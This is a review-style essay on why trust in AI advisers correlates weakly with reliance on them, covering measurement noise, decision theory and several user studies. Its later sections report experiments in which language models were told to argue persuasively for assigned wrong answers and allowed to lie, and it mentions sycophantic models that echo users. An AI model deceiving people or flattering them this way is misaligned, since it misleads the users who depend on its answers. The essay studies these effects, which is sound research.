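Researchers have documented only a handful of people like P11, who disliked AI but opened two firewall ports on its advice. Most of the evidence that trust and reliance differ is statistical. Researchers give a large group a questionnaire and a task, and the two scores are only weakly related. But people may act on their trust fairly consistently, and the questionnaires and tasks may be too crude to show it.

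The usual measure of such a relationship is a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, neither score helps predict the other. Most correlations between trust and reliance are around 0.2. If r is 0.25, about 58% of people with above-average trust also show above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. If r is 0.5, the figure is 67%.

### Noise in the scores

Every score contains some chance variation, because people misread questions, guess, or happen to know something about one of the cases. The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences between them. (It has nothing to do with how reliable the AI system is.) Noise in either score weakens the correlation:

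observed r = true r × √(reliability of trust scale × reliability of behavioural score)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the trust scale has a reliability of 0.85 and the behavioural score has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.85 × 0.5), or about 0.33. Even if people followed advice in exact proportion to their trust, the observed correlation would be only about 0.65.

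A value of 0.85 is realistic for a good questionnaire. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.9 for a five-item scale given to dermatologists. Behavioural scores tend to be worse. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* summarises a series of studies with about 1,500 participants, whose scores on risk-taking tasks were less repeatable than their questionnaire scores.

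One reason is that psychologists designed many laboratory tasks to produce a strong effect in nearly everyone. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures* explains that if everyone reacts alike, the remaining differences between people are small and mostly noise. Experiments on AI advice probably have the same weakness, since their designers usually want to show that an explanation or a warning changes what the average participant does.

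Weak correlations between questionnaires and tasks are also common outside research on trust in machines. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found that self-reported self-control correlates at only 0.10 on average with performance on tasks that should require it. The gap between trust and reliance may therefore come less from AI than from comparing questionnaires with tasks.

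### Questions that don't match the decision

Questionnaires usually measure trust in a system overall, whereas a reliance score counts the particular answers a person follows. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely on spelling and not at all on drug doses might reasonably rate it 3 out of 5. If the task consists of spelling questions, this person will follow nearly every answer, and their reliance will seem too high for their rating.

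Even two self-reports of trust can differ when one is general and the other specific. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), people rated their trust after each trial of an online task and also completed a scale of trust in automation. The correlation was only 0.21, which the paper describes as negative but prints as positive. If general trust predicts trust in a specific task this poorly, it is unlikely to predict behaviour well.

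Küper and colleagues found a similar pattern among the dermatologists. Those more inclined to trust technology in general relied more on the system, but only insofar as they also trusted that particular system.

An overall trust score can also include things that don't matter for the decision. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the assistant's competence predicted reliance (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04), but the other dimensions of trust did not. Averaging all the dimensions would have made trust look less relevant than it was. But this could be a chance finding, because several dimensions were tested and the p value was just under 0.05.

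Timing can also distort the comparison. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that a questionnaire may cover several weeks, while a task covers one session. Experimenters often ask about trust after the last decision, as Carro did with her open questions, so someone who loses confidence near the end can look inconsistent. But late questionnaires can also make people look more consistent than they are, if they judge their trust in the system by recalling how often they followed it.

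### What the trust scales measure

The trust scale by Jian and colleagues is the most common in research on AI. Seven of its 12 statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Researchers who agree reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and then average all 12.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the scale measured one thing, using ratings from the 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. A single underlying factor poorly explained how the answers varied together. The fit became acceptable only with two factors, one for trust and one for distrust.

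A person who admires a chatbot's range but fears its mistakes can therefore get the same middling score as someone with no strong feelings. The first might consult it constantly but reject any answer that seems suspicious, while the second might hardly use it. Separate scores could predict reliance better, but Scharowski and colleagues could not test this because their participants only watched the systems and had no advice to follow.

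Researchers also reword scales for AI, usually without checking that the new version still measures the same thing. Different scales may not be interchangeable either. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two widely used trust scales measure different things.

The questionnaire itself may also change behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Asking people how much they trust a system might make them more careful with it, or more determined to act as they just said they would.

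*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing and length of a trust questionnaire affect how often people agree with an AI system. With help from a system that was not a language model, 149 people judged patterns in pictures of simple shapes. They filled in a long or short questionnaire before either the first or the second block of pictures. Neither timing nor length affected how often they agreed with the system. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but it gives no reason to blame the questionnaire for the gap. Trust and agreement still had a "notably low" correlation. How often people agreed with the system did match the accuracy stated in the instructions.

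### The correlations

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and use. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gives this correlation as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. At 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in use.

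The 25 correlations behind that average run from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. The extremes are weak evidence, since the highest comes from six people and the lowest from 18. Patton also suggests that how often people look at a system to check on it may be a better behavioural sign of trust, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that figure comes from two studies with 41 people in total.

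In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Participants didn't learn the right answers until after they had filled in a trust questionnaire. About half answered in one step and the rest in two. Researchers often recommend the two-step design to make people think for themselves, but here it increased overreliance.

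Küper and colleagues showed 223 dermatologists 24 pictures of skin lesions. The doctors rated each lesion on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the rating of a simulated AI system, and could then change their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. They rated their trust in the AI system, which was also simulated, using a single statement. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army experiment, 17 aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation.

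Studies that correlate trust in language models with reliance on them are rarer. The *PaperTrail* experiment compared an ordinary interface with its own evidence interface, which lets people check a model's claims. It measured reliance by how little people edited the model's text.

| Study | Language model? | Measure of reliance | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton | No | Use of automation or agreement with it | 0.15 on average |
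| Spillner and colleagues | No | Agreement rate | 0.25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | No | Switch rate | 0.25 |
| Küper and colleagues | No | Weight of advice | 0.24 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | No | Accepting a wrong choice of ingredient to remove | Positive |
| Buçinca and colleagues | No | Accepting the whole of a wrong suggestion | Not significant |
| Ranes and colleagues | No | Time spent using automation | Not significant |
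| *PaperTrail*, ordinary interface | Yes | Leaving the model's text unedited | 0.57 |
| *PaperTrail*, evidence interface | Yes | Leaving the model's text unedited | Not significant |

The highest correlation in the table comes from *PaperTrail*, but it disappeared when people used the evidence interface. The researchers suspect that participants who lost trust reacted in opposite ways, which would cancel out in a correlation.

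Trust explained about 5% of the variation in each of Küper and colleagues' three measures of reliance, although two of their reported figures would mean a much stronger link than the table shows. They write that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, 24.1% in how often doctors switched to correct advice, and 21% in how often doctors kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The last two figures are almost certainly correlations misreported as percentages of variation. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variation explained is F / (F + degrees of freedom), where F is the test statistic. For those two measures, the F values of 13.9 and 10.2, with 222 degrees of freedom, give shares of 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of those shares are the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, which match the reported figures.

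The direction of the effects is still informative. Doctors who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its help when they were wrong, but also more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis because of its advice.

### How noisy the behaviour was

Some of these behavioural scores were extremely noisy. In the dermatology experiment, the system's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one 139 times and a right answer into a wrong one 82 times. The 223 doctors therefore averaged about one change each, so a single difficult picture could make a doctor look trusting or stubborn. Buçinca and colleagues calculated overreliance from three wrong suggestions per design, which allows only four possible scores. With 17 aviators, a simple correlation between people would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a correlation of the usual size.

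The published figures from Spillner and colleagues' experiment allow a rough estimate of how reliably the agreement rate measured differences between people. Participants accepted the system's prediction 73% of the time. If they had all been equally likely to accept it, chance over 15 decisions would still have produced a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 11 percentage points in their agreement rates. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points, so little of the variation came from real differences between people. Allowing for some students' cases being easier than others, the reliability of the agreement rate was perhaps 0.2 or 0.3.

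If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.85, the observed correlation of 0.25 implies a true correlation of 0.5 or 0.6. The switch rate varied more between people, and a similar calculation puts both its reliability and its true correlation with trust at about 0.4.

This weakens one of Spillner and colleagues' arguments. They note that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.7, or at least 0.5, and conclude from their correlation of 0.25 that trust and reliance are distinct. But a behavioural score this noisy would have correlated at only 0.4 or 0.5 even with another measure of exactly the same thing. The agreement rate and switch rate reached 0.70 with each other, but both are calculated from the same decisions and so share much of the same random error. Trust and reliance are still distinct, but a low correlation is poor evidence of how much they differ.

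### Why averages can agree when individuals don't

Patton and Wickens also looked separately at experiments that varied the accuracy of the automation. When the system was more accurate, people trusted it more and used it more, although trust rose twice as fast as use. This may seem to contradict the low correlation across people, but the two results are compatible. Suppose four people use a weak system and then a better one:

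| Person | Trust in weak system | Advice followed | Trust in better system | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 70% | 3 | 80% |
| C | 4 | 50% | 5 | 60% |
| D | 4 | 70% | 5 | 80% |
| Average | 3 | 60% | 4 | 70% |

Everyone trusts and follows the better system more, so a researcher who compares the two systems' averages will conclude that trust and reliance are correlated. Within either system, however, the correlation between trust and reliance across people is zero. C, for example, trusts the system more than B does but follows it less.

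Such differences can have ordinary causes. C may rate everything highly, and B may know too little about the subject to do without advice. These traits stay much the same from one system to the next, so they don't affect the change in the averages, but they can obscure the correlation between trust and use across people. A company could therefore find that a better model raises both trust and use among its staff, and still be unable to tell from a trust survey which employees will follow a bad answer.

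Average trust and average reliance don't always move together either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke. Information about an expert system gave users a better idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the system but relied on it just as much as the others.

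### How much measurement can explain

Noise could plausibly reduce the measured correlation between trust and reliance by half or more in an experiment like that of Spillner and colleagues. Its effect in other studies is harder to estimate. Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would rise only to about 0.23 if the behavioural scores had a reliability of 0.5, and to 0.36 if they had a reliability of 0.2. Even a true correlation of 0.6 would leave 64% of the variation in reliance to other causes, such as self-confidence, workload and knowledge of the subject. Ranes and colleagues, for instance, found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high, regardless of the trust they reported.

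Noise is also a poor explanation for differences between the averages of large groups, because random errors in individual scores largely cancel out. It can't easily explain why people who knew little about the subject trusted the simulated system less than others did but relied on it as much. A mismatch between the questions and the decisions might explain this, if those people distrusted the system in general but had even less confidence in their own guesses about particular students.

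Mismatched questions don't explain every individual case either. In the computer security experiment, the four people who followed the chatbot despite rating it very low gave their ratings straight after each topic, so the rating and the behaviour concerned nearly the same advice at nearly the same time.

The cause of a weak correlation hardly matters to an employer or regulator who wants to use a survey to find out who is at risk. If survey answers correlate at 0.25 with what people do, the survey is a poor way to identify those who will follow a wrong answer, even if the correlation would be 0.5 with perfect measurement.

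Researchers could test the measurement explanation by collecting more decisions from each person. If 15 decisions give a reliability of 0.3, a standard formula predicts that 60 similar decisions would give about 0.63. The correlation of 0.25 between trust and agreement should then rise to about 0.36. If it stayed at 0.25, noise in people's decisions would not explain the low correlation.

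## The view that following a distrusted source can be reasonable

A person could report little trust in a chatbot and still often follow it without contradicting themselves, even if both were measured perfectly. Distrust is a judgement about how often the chatbot is wrong, but the decision to use its answer also depends on the alternatives, as it did for P2, the cashier who knew nothing about firewalls.

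### When a doubtful answer is the better bet

Suppose a user faces a question with two possible answers. Her own answer is right with probability p = 0.55. She believes that the model is right with probability q = 0.60, and that its mistakes are independent of hers. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| User wrong | 0.27 | 0.18 |

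The user and the model disagree in 49% of cases. In those cases, the probability that the model is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)] = 0.27 / 0.49 ≈ 0.55

A person who answers 55% of questions correctly on her own, and expects the model to be wrong four times in ten, does better to switch to the model's answer whenever they disagree. Switching every time raises her accuracy to 60%. She could honestly tell a pollster that she doesn't trust the model and still have a switch rate of 100%.

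The rule is to switch to the model's answer if the model's accuracy, q, is greater than the user's, p. This holds even if the user and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make disagreements rarer, but when the two disagree, the more accurate one is still right more often.

This is another reason to expect weak correlations between trust and reliance. A user who thought the model was right 95% of the time would switch exactly as often as the user at 60%, while a user who put it at 50% would never switch. Yet a trust scale would place the user at 60% much closer to the one at 50% than to the one at 95%. Real behaviour is less abrupt, because people are surer of some answers than of others, but it would still depend on the difference between q and p, and most trust questionnaires ask only about the model.

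### Going part of the way

When the answer is a number, people can combine their own estimate with the machine's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display. After each estimate, a computer program (not a language model) recommended a figure. Participants then gave a second estimate and saw the right answer. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse for 20 trials, and then recovered. Errors here are in percentage points:

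| Recommendations | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Most participants seem to have averaged, moving a roughly constant fraction of the distance towards the recommendation. This pattern was the best fit for 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases, but for only 36 in both.

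In the inaccurate phase, people moved about a third of the way towards advice that was worse than their own first estimates, and this made their final estimates slightly better. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If the person's errors and the adviser's errors are independent and average zero, the best weight of advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. That gives roughly 0.25 to 0.3 for the inaccurate recommendations, close to the weight people gave them. It gives about 0.95 for the accurate recommendations, so people gave those far too little weight.

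Someone can therefore truthfully say that a machine is less accurate than they are and still be right to move towards its estimate, so a low trust rating is consistent with a weight of 0.32.

People do not always combine opinions well. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an image classifier's verdict, and could then revise their estimate. When the classifier disagreed with initial estimates of 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. For initial estimates between 40% and 50%, the average rose by only about 8 points.

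Participants thought the classifier was right about 67% of the time. Given that belief, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, would have raised an estimate of 2.5% to only 5%, and one of 45% to about 62%. The confident participants may have suspected that they were overconfident, which would justify a larger change than the rule implies. The unsure participants' small changes are harder to defend.

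### The cost of checking

A user can also look the answer up. Checking is worthwhile when

(accuracy after checking − accuracy without checking) × value of being right > cost of checking

In the two-option example, the user's best guess in a disagreement is right 55% of the time, so a check that always finds the truth raises her chance of being right by 45 percentage points. If the check takes £1 worth of her time, it is worthwhile only when being right is worth more than about £2.20. If she thought the model was right 95% of the time, the threshold would be about £17.

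Distrust should therefore affect how often people check, even where it does not affect how often they switch. The users at 60% and 95% would switch equally often, but the one at 60% should check far more. Participants in Carro's experiment and the computer security experiment had nothing to check with, which ruled out the behaviour in which distrust would most naturally appear.

Some people describe their own habits in similar terms. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of respondents said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the consequences of an error. One respondent said they were more likely to verify an answer "the greater the impact of an incorrect answer", the less they knew about the subject, and the less logical the answer seemed.

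Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In five experiments, 731 people looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. To keep trust from driving the results, the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback after the training rounds.

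The researchers made checking easier for some participants by highlighting the AI's proposed path. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a route unaided was hard. As the researchers had predicted, it made no difference in the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. They had also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Written directions ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow and worked no better than a suggestion alone. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

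Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents. Catching every mistake would have raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over accepting every answer unchecked. This would have earned people an average of a fifth of a cent more per maze at the lower bonus and 10 cents more at the higher one, so many may reasonably have decided not to check at the lower bonus.

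### Tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models partly support the view that people rely on answers they distrust because checking them takes effort. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that providing sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A source gives the reader something to check the answer against, but a fluent explanation may not. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

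Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. In the two experiments where people chose whether to see the model's advice, these stakes reduced requests for it from 5.4 to 4.9 and from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. They also raised the share of questions answered correctly from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. But people with the same stakes and no model got 33% and 27% right, so those with access would still have done better to ignore it.

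Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was right about half the time. Among people who consulted it, paying for right answers and giving immediate feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, and slightly raised the rate at which they accepted right advice. The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so the results don't show how much of the change came from effort and how much from learning.

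The unpaid group had some reason to use the chatbot. They answered 42% of puzzles correctly without it and 50% when it was available. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, its answer was still more likely to be right than the one an average unpaid participant would reach alone. The paid group answered 64% correctly without it and 63% when it was available.

People who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong advice 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% of the time without one. If people accepted advice simply because checking it takes effort, the limit should have increased acceptance by making checking harder. But consulting the chatbot also takes time, so the limit may have deterred the people who would have used it most hastily.

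### Where the argument fails

In the two-option example, following the model becomes a mistake once q falls below p, or 0.55. If q is between 0.45 and 0.55, the user should keep her own answer whatever the model says. If q is below 1 − p, or 0.45, an answer they share is more likely to be wrong than right, so she should always choose the opposite of the model's answer. At q = 0.40, a shared answer is right only 45% of the time, while the opposite of the model's answer is right 60% of the time. With more than two options, a reliably wrong model is less useful because it only helps her rule out one option.

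The example also assumes that both possible mistakes are equally harmful. Opening a firewall port that should stay closed may be much worse than leaving a useful one closed. If it is five times as bad, a user should open the port only if she is more than 83% sure, so a 55% chance that the chatbot is right is far too low. P11 opened two ports on a virtual machine, where the mistake did no harm.

A sycophantic model that only echoes the user adds no information, so its agreement should not make her more confident. Her probability of being right stays at 55%, whereas agreement from an independent model with q = 0.60 would raise it to 65%.

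People can reason carefully and still decide badly if their estimate of q is wrong. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, participants judged faces one after another without learning anyone's age. The classifier was right 76% of the time, but after 160 faces participants estimated its accuracy at about 67%. Even those who had read the true figure estimated it at 68%. Participants' first judgements were right 62% of the time and their revised ones 66%, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted every verdict from the classifier.

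People made the opposite error on the film questions. With those payments, they should have answered only if they were more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with stakes and access to the model reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without access. If those ratings represent probabilities, answering was usually sensible given what people believed, but they were right on only 17% of the questions.

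### Telling reasonable following from habit

An observer can make almost any choice look reasonable by making suitable assumptions about what the person believed and stood to lose. To test the argument, researchers have to measure people's beliefs separately from their actions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, similarly object that studies scoring only final answers cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people using a model that sometimes gave planted misinformation. Those who relied on the model most tended to copy whole passages and skip reading the task. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked the model about it, and then accepted it. These records show how carefully people worked, but not how likely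 they thought the model was to be right.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found signs of both habit and judgement. They gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and a web search button. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites on every question and 63 never did, which looks like habit. But people were much less likely to agree with the chatbot on questions they considered too hard for it, whether or not its answer was right.

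The apparent habit may also have been sensible. Every question carried the same 10p reward, and the effort of searching probably varied little, so a person who found it worthwhile to search for one question might well do so for all six. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy, so those who never searched may have lost little. Participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot only after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

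A better experiment would ask people, before each final decision, how likely their own answer and the model's are to be right, and pay them for accurate estimates. People who follow the model reasonably should switch mostly when they rate its answer above their own, while people who follow it out of habit should switch about as often either way. Because giving estimates might itself make people more thoughtful, a comparison group should make the same decisions without giving them. The experimenter could also randomly vary the reward and the effort of checking from one question to the next. People who weigh the reward against the effort should check more when the reward is high or checking is easy, while people acting from habit should check about equally often throughout.

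## Whether people can adjust their reliance without learning the right answers

To choose sensibly between their own answer and a chatbot's, people need some idea of how often the chatbot is right. They could learn this by finding out the correct answers afterwards, but they often ask about things they don't know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and may depend on many things besides the advice.

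In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Cameron Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments. They varied the quality of an adviser's first four answers, then measured how many people followed its fifth.

### When people saw the right answers

In the first experiment, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were tricky. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Participants got 49% right on average, about the same as random guessing.

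Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants only that the advisor might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered two questions the participant had answered correctly and two they had answered incorrectly, all with high confidence. The adviser agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

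The fifth conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. The share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer was 95% if its record was perfect, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The adviser with the perfect record was just as persuasive when its fifth answer was false.

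People therefore learned from the adviser's record, but many still followed an adviser that had just misled them four times. By the reasoning in the previous section, switching made sense only for someone who still expected the adviser to be right more than half the time, perhaps because of long experience with better chatbots.

The 61% also includes people who might have changed their answer anyway. Average confidence in the first answer to the final question was 21%. Jones and colleagues assumed that people with no confidence would switch half the time by chance and people who were certain would never switch, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The switch rate with the adviser that was always wrong was 21 percentage points above this baseline. But nobody measured the baseline by having a group answer twice without an adviser. If unsure people tend to repeat their first answer, the true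 baseline was lower and the adviser's influence was larger.

Being unsure about a question affected how often people switched. Over the first four conversations, which were about questions people felt sure about, the switch rate for the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35%. It rose again in the fifth, which was about a question they were unsure about.

### When people did not see them

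In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the procedure with 128 students but did not reveal the correct answers. The final switch rates did not differ detectably among the adviser that had always been right (90%), the one that had been right half the time (88%), and the one that had given four false answers in a row (89%).

Since the first two experiments took place at different times, their students might have differed in some relevant way. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They also made the adviser's task much harder by having it argue for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Every switch was therefore overreliance, and the chance baseline was only about 3%.

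About half of these students talked to the model. The others saw a bare hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which named an answer and gave no reasons. These are the final switch rates:

| Form of advice | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
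| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The result of the second experiment held up. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, not a significant difference). With feedback, most people who knew the model had been wrong four times kept their correct answers, and the 21% who switched were not significantly more than expected by chance.

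Feedback also made people more likely to follow the model's first mistake. People who had seen the model proved right four times followed that mistake 67% of the time, compared with 38% of people who had the same four conversations without learning the answers. Jones and colleagues do not test this difference separately, but with roughly 50 people in each group, a gap of 29 points would rarely arise by chance. The feedback correctly showed participants that the model had been reliable so far, which made them more likely to accept its next answer. Even full feedback on past answers can't protect people from the occasional mistakes of a model that is usually right.

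These experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is when it makes a mistake. The models were trying to win, whereas an ordinary chatbot may hedge or back down when challenged. Even the models in these experiments gave up in 4% of conversations, almost always when they were defending a false answer. Participants also earned nothing for being right. The evidence on what happens without feedback comes entirely from students at one university, who had five short conversations in a single session.

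### Hints and human advisers

Conversation persuaded people to switch much more often than hints did, with overall switch rates of 42% and 17%. But when people saw the correct answers, a perfect record, compared with a record of constant error, multiplied the odds of switching by roughly eight in conversation and five with hints, and the difference between these effects was not significant. People may therefore have learned to use the model's answer by noticing how well it predicted the truth, without needing to build up trust in a conversational partner.

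In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone learned the correct answers. Participants' final switch rate with GPT-5 was 90% when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. With human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

This doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to an equally knowledgeable person, because the human advisers were amateurs who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Their typical message was about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People may give little weight to a correct answer when an adviser defends it with false claims.

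In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any record, 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported a similar result for advice from people, finding that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

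People's reliance on GPT-5 may also have grown somewhat, though. It argued for the true answer in most of those first conversations, which made persuasion easier. A fairer comparison uses only conversations where the researchers randomly chose whether it argued for a true or a false answer. In these, the switch rate rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record.

### What participants said about the adviser

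After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on several scales from 1 to 7. One rating was how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation, and another was how often it had said things that were wrong. The table sets these ratings beside the final switch rates in the first two experiments:

| Correct answers revealed? | Measure | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
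|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likely to follow in real life | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Yes | How often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Yes | Final switch rate | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No | Likely to follow in real life | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| No | How often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| No | Final switch rate | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues say that self-reports mostly tracked reliance, and this was true when people received feedback. As the adviser's record got worse, people relied on it less and said they would be less likely to follow it.

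The main exception is the adviser that was always wrong. People rated their likely compliance with it at only 2.5 on average, but adopted its answer in 61% of final conversations. These figures don't by themselves show that people follow advice they distrust, because the low ratings and the switches may have come from different people. If the 39% who kept their own answer all gave the adviser a 1, and the 61% who switched gave it 3.5 on average, the overall average would still be about 2.5. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare each person's rating with that person's final decision.

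The ratings and decisions also differed in stakes and timing. Participants rated how they would behave in real life, where a mistake could hurt them, but made their decisions in a quiz with no reward for accuracy. They gave their ratings after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some had just found out that the adviser had misled them again. They may have had a higher opinion of it a few minutes earlier, when they switched.

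As a group, people without feedback judged that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two (3.0 compared with 4.0), yet they followed all three equally. They saw no difference between the adviser that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong, and their willingness to follow the advisers in real life did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, people without feedback did not notice a difference in how often the model erred, but they rated the one that was always wrong as less persuasive and more deceptive.

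One of the two explanations Jones and colleagues offer for this remaining gap is that participants sensed the adviser was unreliable, but too weakly to affect what they did. This would support the pessimistic view that distrust gives little protection.

Alternatively, their behaviour may have shaped their ratings. In the early conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, people ended up accepting its answer 83% of the time if it was always right but only 53% of the time if it was always wrong. When they were later asked how often it had erred, they may have remembered how often they had rejected its answers. In that case, the ratings would not show that people had recognised the adviser as unreliable before the final question. An experimenter could test this by asking for the ratings just before the final conversation and checking whether people who had rejected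 more of the early advice gave lower ratings.

On either reading, people resisted particular falsehoods without becoming more sceptical of the adviser that gave them. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Participants in the four experiments could resist falsehoods mainly when they already felt sure of their answer. Those who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 points more likely to accept a true argument from a model than a false one. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Studying the subject did not seem to help much. People who reported more training in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

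### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

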